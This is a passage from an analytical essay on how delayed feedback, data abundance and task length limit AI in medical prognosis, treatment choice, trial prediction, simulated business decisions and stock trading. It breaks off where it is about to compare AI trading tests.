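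Shmatko and colleagues simulated the future health of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60. About 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year. Twenty years later, fewer than 14% were, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions based only on age and sex. Most of the benefit of knowing a person's medical history had therefore disappeared. Their model is better at estimating how common each disease will be in a large group, where chance differences between individuals average out.

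Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use. It predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test that measures average blood sugar over recent months. Delphi-2M did not have the test result, and more diagnosis histories would not have supplied it.

The model also learned how UK Biobank had collected its data. It predicted septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital records as in people who had none. Some of the people with records were sicker, but some of those without had none only because the study lacked their hospital data. UK Biobank also recruited people mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, all of whom had survived until they joined, so a model trained on its data can underestimate the risk of death at younger ages however long the researchers wait for outcomes.

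### Ten patients or several thousand

The data-abundance account predicts that a model trained on a few patients will do much worse than one trained on thousands. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing specialised medical models with general language models. One task was to use tables of measurements, such as blood pressure and heart rate, to identify which patients had died in hospital. AdaCare, a specialised model, was trained on either 8,750 patients or ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o had no training for the task, although one version of its prompt included worked examples.

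| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| AdaCare, trained on 8,750 patients | 0.943 |
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 0.860 |
| AdaCare, trained on ten patients | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 0.762 |

The specialised model clearly outperformed GPT-4o when trained on thousands of patients. When trained on ten, it did worse than GPT-4o, but only if GPT-4o's prompt included examples. The test set contained just 17 deaths among 200 patients, so an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, as large as GPT-4o's lead. The tables also covered the whole hospital stay, including the last measurements before a death, so the task was closer to recognising a death than to forecasting one.

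The second task was a real forecast: models had to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using only the notes that doctors and nurses wrote in the patient's first 24 hours there. DeepSeek-R1, a general model with no training for the task, reached an AUROC of 0.908. GatorTron, a language model built for medical text and then trained on this task, reached 0.880. With only 20 deaths, that gap could easily be luck. But DeepSeek-R1 did at least about as well as GatorTron, even though GatorTron had earlier been trained on notes from the same collection.

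General models do much better with notes than with tables. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.657 with tables and 0.863 with doctors' discharge summaries. The best specialised model scored 0.825 with the tables. GPT-5's success with the summaries is partly due to the doctors, who had already picked out what matters.

#### Where the general models' advantage comes from

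In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 the details and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients, then asked them to predict the outcomes of others. One dataset covered deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other two covered cancer diagnoses. All three datasets became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs. With ten patients, the language models did about as well as conventional machine-learning programs did with 50.

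Bigan and Dufour then removed the medical meaning from the data. They renamed "creatinine", a measure of kidney function, "C1", deleted the units, and replaced "dies" and "survives" with 1 and 0. The statistical patterns stayed the same, but the language models' advantage disappeared. It had come from prior medical knowledge, not from a better method of finding patterns in ten cases.

The general models lose their lead once there are enough patients to train a conventional program. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-5.3 Instant with a conventional program trained on 1,016 people with bleeding in the brain. The program predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.861 to 0.874 for GPT-5.3 Instant, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.3 Instant also greatly overestimated the risk of death. With a plain prompt,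 it gave 44% of the survivors a risk of at least 50%. With examples in the prompt, it did so for 62%, perhaps because every example was a patient who had died.

Bigan and Dufour also found that the language models' raw probabilities were poor, with most close to 0% or 100%. Correcting these probabilities against known outcomes made their Brier scores similar to those of the best conventional programs. General knowledge can therefore help a model rank patients, but the model still needs some local outcomes to estimate risks well enough for a doctor to use.

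These experiments divide the data-abundance account into two versions. In one, only task-specific data matter, meaning records of similar patients and what happened to them. In the other, general data such as textbooks, research papers and case reports also matter. For a rare disease with few patients on record but a large literature, the first version predicts that AI will do badly, and the second that it may do fairly well. Both predict poor results for a new disease that nobody has written about.

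General data also make delay less important. When a drug is too new to have five-year results, a language model's training data may still include the long-term effects of similar drugs. But someone had to wait for those results, and the new drug may not behave like the old ones.

### Comparisons with doctors

Beating another program doesn't show that a model is better than a doctor. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) tested a model directly against doctors at City of Hope, an American cancer centre. From December 2019 to August 2021, whenever staff ordered a new treatment for a patient whose cancer had spread, they had to say whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. The model calculated the same patients' risks. The 74 cancer specialists couldn't see its predictions, and it didn't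 use theirs. This produced 3,099 pairs of predictions.

The model's AUROC was 0.812 and the specialists' was 0.598, but those figures exaggerate the gap. The specialists could answer only yes or no, while the model gave scores that could also separate patients within the yes and no groups. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of deaths caught and the share of survivors correctly identified. The specialists caught 29.7% of deaths and correctly identified 90.0% of survivors, which gives 0.598. The model's AUROC falls to about 0.63 if its scores are also reduced to yes or no, at a cut-off that catches the same share of deaths.

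A better comparison is how often a warning was right. Of the patients the specialists thought might die within three months, 34.8% did. When the model's cut-off was set to catch the same share of deaths as the specialists, 60.0% of its warnings were right. When the model and the specialist both gave a warning, 68.6% were right, so each prediction contained some information that the other lacked.

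The model's advantage came mainly from patients very close to death. When Zachariah and colleagues left out predictions made in the last 36 days of life, the model's warnings were right about as often as the specialists'. We would expect this if AI loses its lead as the wait for an outcome gets longer, but a simpler explanation is that blood tests change sharply in the last weeks of life and the model used them well. A three-month study can't show whether the model or the specialists would better predict five-year survival.

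The model had learned from 28,484 patients. A doctor who followed up 500 patients a year would need 57 years to follow up that many. Records therefore help models most where each doctor sees few outcomes, as often happens when outcomes come late and patients have changed doctors. In such fields, delay could hold people back more than it does AI.

### Failures at new hospitals

A model that works well on one set of records may fail elsewhere, even when the outcome arrives quickly. In 2018 Epic released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined independent tests covering 922,754 cases and found an average of 0.65. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model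 of Sepsis*, results at different hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons. One is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could appear to predict sepsis when it was detecting the doctor's suspicion. Epic's definition of sepsis also differed from the clinical criteria that later researchers used.

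Epic's second version avoids some of these problems, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it live on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before staff first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the second version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, so its predictions did not just reflect what doctors already suspected.

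Hospitals still needed different alert cut-offs to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The cut-off was a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three hospitals. With these cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged went on to develop sepsis.

Other models have lost less accuracy in new places. Delphi-2M had an AUROC of 0.69 when Shmatko and colleagues tested it on later British data, and 0.67 on 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining. It may have stayed nearly as accurate because it relies on diagnoses, which countries record in similar ways, rather than on when a particular hospital orders tests or drugs. Waxler and colleagues did not test Curiosity on hospitals outside its training data, so its accuracy there could be lower than they reported.

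Live tests remain rare. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, found that 27 had tested a model on outside data and only three had any evidence from patients followed forward in time. Late outcomes can't be the main reason, because most patients' outcomes in intensive care are known within weeks. Researchers can test a model on old records without installing it in a hospital. For five-year prognosis, the wait for outcomes makes the shortage of live tests worse, since a live test of the newest Curiosity model could not finish before August 2031.

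### Delay, data and task length in prognosis

The sepsis model's failure counts against the idea that quick feedback is enough for reliable AI. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, half the patients who developed sepsis met the criteria for it within four to nine hours of arriving. Epic also sold a model that predicted readmission, which takes up to 30 days to check. In independent tests, it had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported. The readmission model lost much less accuracy at new hospitals than the sepsis model did. In Hogarth's terms, sepsis prediction was a wicked environment despite its fast feedback, because the model was trained under different conditions from those in which hospitals used it.

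Nagarathnam and colleagues provide a rough test of the data-abundance account with the delay held constant. Their model predicted, over two years, asthma attacks in people with asthma and painful crises in people with sickle cell disease, a much rarer inherited blood disorder. Among adults, its AUROC was 0.834 for asthma attacks and 0.915 for sickle cell crises, and among children the two were about equal. If the number of cases were decisive, the model should have done better on asthma. Sickle cell crises may be easier to predict because some patients have them repeatedly. With 172 million patients, there may also be enough cases of even a fairly rare disease. The data-abundance account is more convincing when the comparison is between ten patients and several thousand.

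The task-horizon account applies to Curiosity because the model has to simulate a patient's appointments over two years to estimate a two-year risk. A doctor can estimate that risk without imagining each appointment. Nagarathnam and colleagues allowed up to 1,500 tokens for each 30-day simulation in children and 4,000 for each two-year one. They doubled the amount of history and simulated future the model could handle at once, partly because the old limit had often cut long simulations short. They still discard unfinished simulations, which are most common for long periods and for patients with many medical events. If Curiosity does worse on longer prognoses, the cause could be the length of these simulations rather than late feedback. Developers could test this by training a second model on the same records to predict the two-year risk directly.

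## Choosing treatments and other actions with late consequences

A doctor who knows that a patient has a 30% risk of dying within a year still doesn't know which treatment would lower it. Replay, which lets prognosis models learn from old records, helps much less with that choice. A patient's recovery on drug A is evidence about a recommendation to give drug A, but researchers can't use it to score a recommendation to give drug B, however long they wait.

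### Prognosis and treatment effect

Statisticians write a prognosis as E[Y|X], the average outcome Y among patients with characteristics X, such as age and diagnosis. To define a treatment's effect, they consider two possible outcomes for each patient, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect for patients with characteristics X is E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], the average difference between the two outcomes, but each patient's record contains only one of them.

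Doctors choose treatments for a reason, so treated and untreated patients usually differ before treatment starts. The difference between their average outcomes may therefore not be the effect of the treatment.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. The invented numbers in the table show how this can happen.

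| Patients | Risk of death with ordinary care | Risk of death with intensive care | Care they received | Death rate on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | 8% | Intensive | 8% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 6% | Ordinary | 11% |

The 8% figure is a correct forecast of deaths among asthma patients under usual care, but if a hospital used it to keep them out of intensive care, their risk of death would rise to 20%. Intensive care therefore prevents 12 deaths per 100 of these patients (0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12), while comparing the two recorded death rates suggests it prevents only three. A million more records of the same kind would make the 8% estimate more precise, but they still wouldn't show that the risk without intensive care is 20%.

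The most accurate program in the pneumonia project was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned other patterns of this kind that nobody could see. Most deaths from pneumonia happen within weeks, so late feedback did not cause the problem.

Researchers can try to correct for doctors' choices by comparing treated and untreated patients who are alike in every recorded way. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and if similar patients sometimes got different treatments. The asthma example fails the second condition. Few hospital records meet the first, because doctors also act on impressions they never write down.

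### Trials that have already finished

A randomised trial solves the problem by assigning treatments at random. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the difference between their outcomes is an estimate of the treatment effect.

Completed trials also allow a form of replay, which lets developers test any number of new models without treating more patients. Suppose a trial assigned 1,000 patients to one of two drugs by coin toss. A new model reads each patient's details and picks a drug. About 500 of the patients will happen to have received the drug it picked, and their average outcome is a fair estimate of how all 1,000 would have done if doctors had followed the model.

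This kind of replay uses up data quickly when there are several decisions. If the trial had chosen between two treatments by coin toss every month for ten months, only about one patient in 1,024 would have received all ten treatments the model would have picked. Some statistical methods waste less data but rely on further assumptions about how patients respond. Even with a single decision, estimating the difference between two treatments takes about four times as many patients as estimating one average equally precisely, because each group contains only half the patients and the errors of both groups add up.

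Old trials also cover only the questions that someone funded, and they often exclude patients who are very old or have several illnesses. A new treatment has no completed trials, so someone still has to run one and wait for the results.

### Simulating the treatment

Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that wait with a model called HealthFormer, described in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*. They trained it on 667 kinds of measurement, from blood tests to sleep recordings, collected in a study of more than 15,000 people. To simulate a drug, they give the model two copies of a person's history, one with a token for the drug added, and compare its predictions.

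They checked the simulations against 41 results from published trials. For each result, they created artificial patients who matched the trial's description of its participants, simulated the treatment and compared the predicted change with the published one. The model predicted the direction of all 41 changes correctly, and 30 of its predictions fell within the trial's 95% interval. It could not have memorised the trials' results, because it had learned from people's measurements and not from medical papers.

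| Treatment and measurement | Predicted change | Change in the trial (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% (6.5–8.5%) |
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% (17.5–19.7%) |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% (1.5–3.3%) |
| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% (35.5–38.5%) |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% (43–49%) |

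A model that always predicted an improvement would have matched HealthFormer in getting all 41 directions right, because the treatments that Lutsker and colleagues describe had all improved the measurement in question. Predicting the size of each effect is a harder test, and it matters more to a doctor choosing between two drugs that both work. HealthFormer predicted almost the same fall in cholesterol from the two statins, but the trial found a difference of nine percentage points. In a separate twelve-month simulation, it did rank five cholesterol treatments in the right order.

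The results also measure change from the start of the trial, which includes whatever would have happened without the drug. In one trial, systolic blood pressure fell by 17.4% on losartan, and HealthFormer predicted 15.0%. But patients in the comparison group, who took an older drug, improved almost as much. A model can predict such a change well without being able to predict which drug is better.

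Lutsker and colleagues also tested the model on 200 people who had followed a personalised diet for six months in a trial. Predicted and actual changes in diastolic blood pressure correlated at 0.78. However, the model had already received up to six months of these people's glucose readings and diet logs, and any test results obtained during the trial. Across the main measurements, the average correlation was 0.64 with all this information but 0.39 with only the measurements from before the diet began, which are all that anyone has when choosing a treatment.

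The researchers describe what HealthFormer learns as associations and do not present it as a way to estimate causal effects. Its training data came from people whose doctors had chosen their drugs, so it could repeat the asthma mistake. Agreement with past trials makes that mistake less likely for the treatments in those trials, but offers little assurance about a drug that works in a new way.

### Early measurements in place of late outcomes

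HealthFormer's trial comparisons covered measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol, but not heart attacks or deaths. Researchers call such a measurement a surrogate outcome when they use it in place of a later outcome that matters more to patients. Surrogates can shorten a wait of years to weeks. They are also attractive for training AI, because researchers can measure blood pressure in every patient, while only a few patients have a heart attack in any given year.

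The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a drug can improve a surrogate outcome and still increase deaths. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed them expecting to save lives. CAST took patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

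The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate outcome, in every one of these patients. An AI system trained to suppress these beats would have learned to prescribe drugs that more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats were useful for prognosis, but the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, and counting extra beats did not capture that harm.

LDL cholesterol and blood pressure are more reliable surrogates because many long trials have tested whether lowering them prevents heart attacks and strokes. Researchers had to wait for those results before they could trust the surrogates. A surrogate therefore saves time in testing later treatments of a similar kind, but relying on it is riskiest for treatments that work differently.

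### Predicting the results of trials

If AI could predict a trial's result accurately enough, some trials might be unnecessary. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI predictions on drug trials whose results were not yet public. It used web searches to exclude any trial with earlier results, including partial ones in news articles and company reports. One test had 857 questions about 240 trials whose first results appeared after 31 August 2025.

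The table shows balanced accuracy on the two main types of question. For yes-or-no questions, balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of "yes" and "no" cases that a forecaster gets right, so always answering "yes" scores 50%.

| Forecaster | Will the treatment do significantly better than the alternative? | Will the trial meet its goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, a conventional statistical program | 61.6% | 66.5% |
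| Small neural network | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with results of similar trials | 74.1% | 62.7% |
| o3-mini, with web search | 74.0% | 62.8% |

All of them did better than chance, but none came close to making a trial unnecessary. If half of all treatments succeeded and a forecaster was right 74% of the time about both successes and failures, about a quarter of the treatments it approved would fail. The newest language model in the test dates from November 2025, so current ones may do better. But even someone who knew a drug's true effect would sometimes predict the wrong result, because researchers typically plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the effect they hope for.

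A model can also predict a trial's result without knowing what the drug does. Large trials can detect small effects, and the two conventional programs could use facts such as a trial's size and phase. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) describes a way to test for knowledge of the treatments. A model predicts each trial's result twice, once with the full description and once with the treatment details removed. Only the improvement from including those details shows that it has learned something about the treatments.

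The same caution applies to predictions of harm. *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results* (2025) used the registrations of 22,107 trials to predict which of two groups would have the higher rate of serious adverse events. The best model's AUROC was 0.776. Some of that performance could come from recognising which group was taking a placebo.

*DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the role of the treatment more directly by starting with a similar trial whose result is known and changing one detail at a time, such as the drug or the kind of patient. At each step, a language model predicts how the change would alter the result. This makes good use of old trials, but the prediction depends on finding a close match, which is hardest for the newest kinds of drug.

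Trial registrations could also be used to test the effect of delay directly, because they list when researchers will measure each outcome. If AI were much better at predicting 12-week results than five-year results in similarly sized trials of similar drugs, that would support the feedback-loop account.

### A drug that still needs a trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the drug. Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the company identified the protein at the end of 2019. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI can take a project from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

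In an earlier 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in those on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, according to Respiratory Therapy. That was encouraging, but the groups were small and the measurement was early. Patients with this disease typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and several other drugs for it have failed in late trials.

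Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before a company normally applies for approval. If all goes well, approval should follow four years later, in September 2030. Proffitt reports a schedule that shows how the time is divided.

| Stage | Planned end | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 months |
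| Treating the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 months |
| Analysing the first results | December 2029 | 1 month |
| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Waiting for approval | September 2030 | 6 months |

By September 2030, almost 11 years will have passed since Insilico identified the protein. If AI could design a drug instantly, it would save at most 18 months by Zhavoronkov's figures. But only 12 of the remaining 48 months are spent waiting for the treatment to take effect in the last patient. Finding patients takes more than twice as long, and more hospitals or better recruitment could shorten that stage. Much of the apparent delay in medical feedback is time spent collecting enough cases.

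### A simulated business

A business's decisions also affect what it can learn from the results. If a wholesaler sells out of broccoli at noon, its records show how much it sold but not how much more it could have sold. A simulator can supply the missing comparison by rerunning the same morning with a different order size and the same chance events.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces such a simulator, SMB Bench. A language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler on each of 90 mornings. Every morning starts a new conversation, so the model can rely only on the business's records and its own notes. The wholesaler supplies walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering customers. The model can protect those six from shortages with a standing instruction to buy missing goods locally, at about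 two and a half times the wholesale price.

The simulator has six businesses, each in three versions that look the same on the first morning. In the normal version, short deliveries don't affect later orders. In the second, customers who receive short deliveries gradually order less, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce their orders by two-thirds. In the third, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

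Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs by 16 models. They compared the models with a simple program that uses the last 14 days of sales to decide how much to buy, keeps no notes and never changes its rule. Only three models made more money on average than this program. The table shows those three, two others and the average of all 16.

| Buyer | Average profit, normal quarters | Average profit, changed quarters |
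|---|---|---|
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | $2,701 | −$13,786 |
| Average of 16 models | $6,430 | −$4,259 |

The researchers then examined 323 runs by nine of the models in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also protected all six customers within three mornings of writing this in only 12 runs (3.7% of the 323). Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but did not protect all six customers in time in any of them.

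These percentages make the models look somewhat worse than they were, because they don't count protection that a model set up on the first two mornings as a response. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon protected nearly all their customers' orders by day 14, so they had less to notice. But the other models still had many orders left to protect. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it did not start protecting customers until day 71.

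Gemini 4 Argon responded better in one run. On day 2 it protected two customers and left the other four unprotected. By day 10, orders from the four had roughly halved while orders from the two had held steady, and it protected the four that morning. Protecting only two customers at first had created the comparison that ordinary records lack, although the model had not chosen them at random.

### Separating delay from task length

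Models on SMB Bench must run a business for 90 mornings and deal with consequences that appear days or weeks after a decision. Either the feedback-loop account or the task-horizon account could therefore explain the models' poor results.

The normal and changed quarters provide a partial test, because both last 90 mornings. The average model trailed the fixed rule by about $3,600 in normal quarters and $8,900 in changed ones, and task length alone can't explain the difference. But all nine models in the detailed analysis bought 5% to 42% less than the fixed rule, and buying too little costs more when customers leave because of it, so the gap would have widened even if customers had reacted the next day. The fixed rule doesn't detect delayed consequences either, but it avoids many of them by keeping enough stock.

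Models also failed when feedback was quick. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. GPT-6 Astra wrote that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, then ran out of it on nine of the next ten days. Delay can't explain these mistakes, because stockouts appeared in the model's records the next morning.

Other failures came from the length of the job. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save more text than the notebook accepted at once. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving a note, and it did much worse in those runs than usual on the same tasks. A model without notes will struggle to connect this week's orders with last month's deliveries, so a longer task can make a given delay more harmful.

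A delay inside a simulator also differs from one in a medical trial because a simulated quarter takes far less than 90 days to run, so developers can collect thousands of late consequences without waiting. SMB Bench tests whether a model can connect a result with a decision from weeks earlier, not the strict reading of the feedback-loop account, which is about how long developers wait between rounds of training.

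Bansal and colleagues used this advantage to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. In an early attempt, they rewarded single decisions about restocking onions. The model's scores on those decisions improved, but the business's 90-day profit fell because products share delivery fees and cash. As in CAST, improving the early measure made the later outcome worse. The researchers then ran the model four times from the same morning and rewarded the runs that ended the quarter with more profit than an earlier run had made.

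This training reduced how often the model withdrew protection from customers of a business it had not seen, from 5.8 to 1.0 times per quarter. The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the difference of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133 and could easily be due to chance. The model recognised the effects of empty shelves about as often as before, so training mainly changed how consistently it acted.

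Researchers could separate the effects of delay and task length by varying them separately in the same simulator. For delay, customers would react to short deliveries either the next day or three weeks later, with the total cost of ignoring them kept equal. For task length, the model would either do all the buying for 90 mornings or leave the buying to the fixed rule and decide only once a week which customers to protect.

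| | Customers react the next day | Customers react three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Model makes every decision | Long task, short delay | Long task, long delay |
| Model makes one decision a week | Short task, short delay | Short task, long delay |

Researchers would compare the models' results in each version with the best a buyer could do if it knew how customers react. If delay is the main problem, models should fall further short of that standard when customers react late, even with only one decision a week. If task length is the main problem, models should fall short when they make every decision, even if customers react the next day. If models do badly only when both the task and the delay are long, neither explanation would be enough by itself.

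Another version could keep the three-week delay but tell the model at the start that short deliveries drive customers away. If the model then avoided short deliveries, its difficulty would have been discovering that link. If it still failed to act, as Grok 4.7 did after writing down the link itself, faster feedback would probably not have helped much.

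## Investment returns and the difference between delay and noise

Someone who predicts tomorrow's share prices learns tomorrow how good the prediction was, and can practise on decades of daily prices. If quick feedback and plentiful data were enough, AI should be very good at this. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a leading AI model search the web each night and rate the shares of about 1,000 large American companies on how attractive they would be to buy for one day. Across about 156,000 ratings, the correlation between a share's rating and its return the next day was 0.00.

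The main obstacle is noise. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a share will return 10 percentage points more than usual over the next year. That advantage averages about 0.04 points a day, whereas daily returns in Chen and Pu's data had a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is about 75 times as large.

A longer wait makes the noise smaller relative to the advantage. Over a year of 252 trading days, the advantage adds up to 10 points, but the random movements partly cancel out, so their standard deviation grows only to about 48 points (3 × √252), or about five times the advantage. In an article for City St George's, University of London, Mahony describes an AI model whose errors in forecasting American share returns were about 30% smaller than those of a simple historical average, and about half as large for five-year returns. The forecasts start in 2020, so they cover only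 one complete five-year period, but the result shows that a later outcome can be easier to predict.

### How long skill takes to show

Waiting longer for each result makes it more reliable but leaves fewer results, and for a single strategy the two effects cancel out. Investors compare returns with noise using the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of cash, divided by the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns). A fund that beats cash by 8 points a year with a volatility of 16 points has a ratio of 0.5. After n years, the standard error of its average return is 16/√n. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is 0.5 × √n and reaches the usual threshold of 2 after 16 years. To test whether a fund beats the market, investors do the same calculation with its return above the market's.

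| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Time until the t-statistic reaches 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 83 years |
| 0.43 | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 5 months |

The first two ratios come from TradingAgents, an AI system in which several language models play roles such as analyst and risk manager. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a one-year test of the system on five stocks. Its ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after, so costs almost quadrupled the time needed to show that the returns were not luck.

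Checking the results every day does not shorten the wait. One trading day brings 1/252 of the yearly return but about 1/16 of the yearly volatility, so each daily result is much weaker evidence than a yearly one. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 still needs 16 years, or about 4,000 daily results.

Making many independent bets shortens the time needed to tell skill from luck. Suppose a trader wins 51% of even-money bets of one dollar. The average gain is 2 cents and the standard deviation is about a dollar, so the t-statistic reaches 2 after 10,000 bets. That takes 40 years at one bet per trading day, but about five months at 100 a day. Gencay (2026) notes in *What survives honest evaluation?* that firms making thousands of trades a day can build up convincing evidence within months.

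Bets on related events add much less information than independent ones, as with the forecasting questions that all depended on the 2024 election. In February 2026, FutureSearch compared its AI's forecasts with prices on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and listed the 30 questions where they differed most. Five were about the United States acquiring Greenland.

### Why known patterns disappear

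Share prices differ from storms and diseases because forecasts can change them. Suppose shares reliably rose by 1% every Friday. Traders who noticed would buy on Thursday, which would push up Thursday's price and shrink Friday's rise. Once traders bought enough shares on Thursdays, the pattern would disappear, but a model trained on the old prices would keep predicting it.

*Profitability of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting the S&P 500 Index* reports a decline of this kind. Its researchers used fifteen machine-learning models to forecast the index one day ahead. Before trading costs, the best models earned abnormal returns of up to 24% a year from 1970 to 1987, but only 9% from 1988 to 2024. Chen and Pu also cite earlier research showing that returns from a pattern tend to shrink after academics publish it.

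Share prices can adjust to news before a trader can act on it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a share for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% a trade when the test wrongly let it trade at prices from before the evening's headlines, but it lost 0.07% when it had to wait for the next morning's opening price. The news did affect the price, but other traders had already acted on it.

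Thinly traded markets leave more mistakes to exploit. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines how much a trader would have made on Kalshi by following various election models. No model would have made a profit in the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. Only one model was clearly profitable, in races for individual House districts, which attracted less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts.

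Profit is therefore a poor measure of forecasting accuracy. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 70 cents and the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% is right but makes nothing on average by trading it. An AI system could match superforecasters and still lose money, especially if it does no better than copying the market price, which is true of many entries on ForecastBench.

### Tests of AI traders

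Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, is one of the best-known live contests. In its first season, which ended in November 2025, six language models traded cryptocurrencies. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5. In a later round, eight models traded American technology shares in four contests, starting each with $10,000. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that together they lost about a third of their money.

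*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi between January and March 2026, and all six lost money. xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February and down 20% by 9 March, so its apparent skill depended on the date it was measured. On Polymarket, where the models could choose from all available questions, they lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks, but one made no trades and another made only 18.

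HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a test in which ten models each traded currencies, a share index and precious metals with $100,000. DeepSeek's model lost the most, although a DeepSeek model had come second in Alpha Arena's cryptocurrency season.

Chen and Pu obtained the best result. They collected their ratings live from April 2025 to January 2026 and calculated what an investor would have earned by holding the 20 highest-rated shares each day. The table compares the four tests and shows the yearly Sharpe ratio each would need for a t-statistic of 2.

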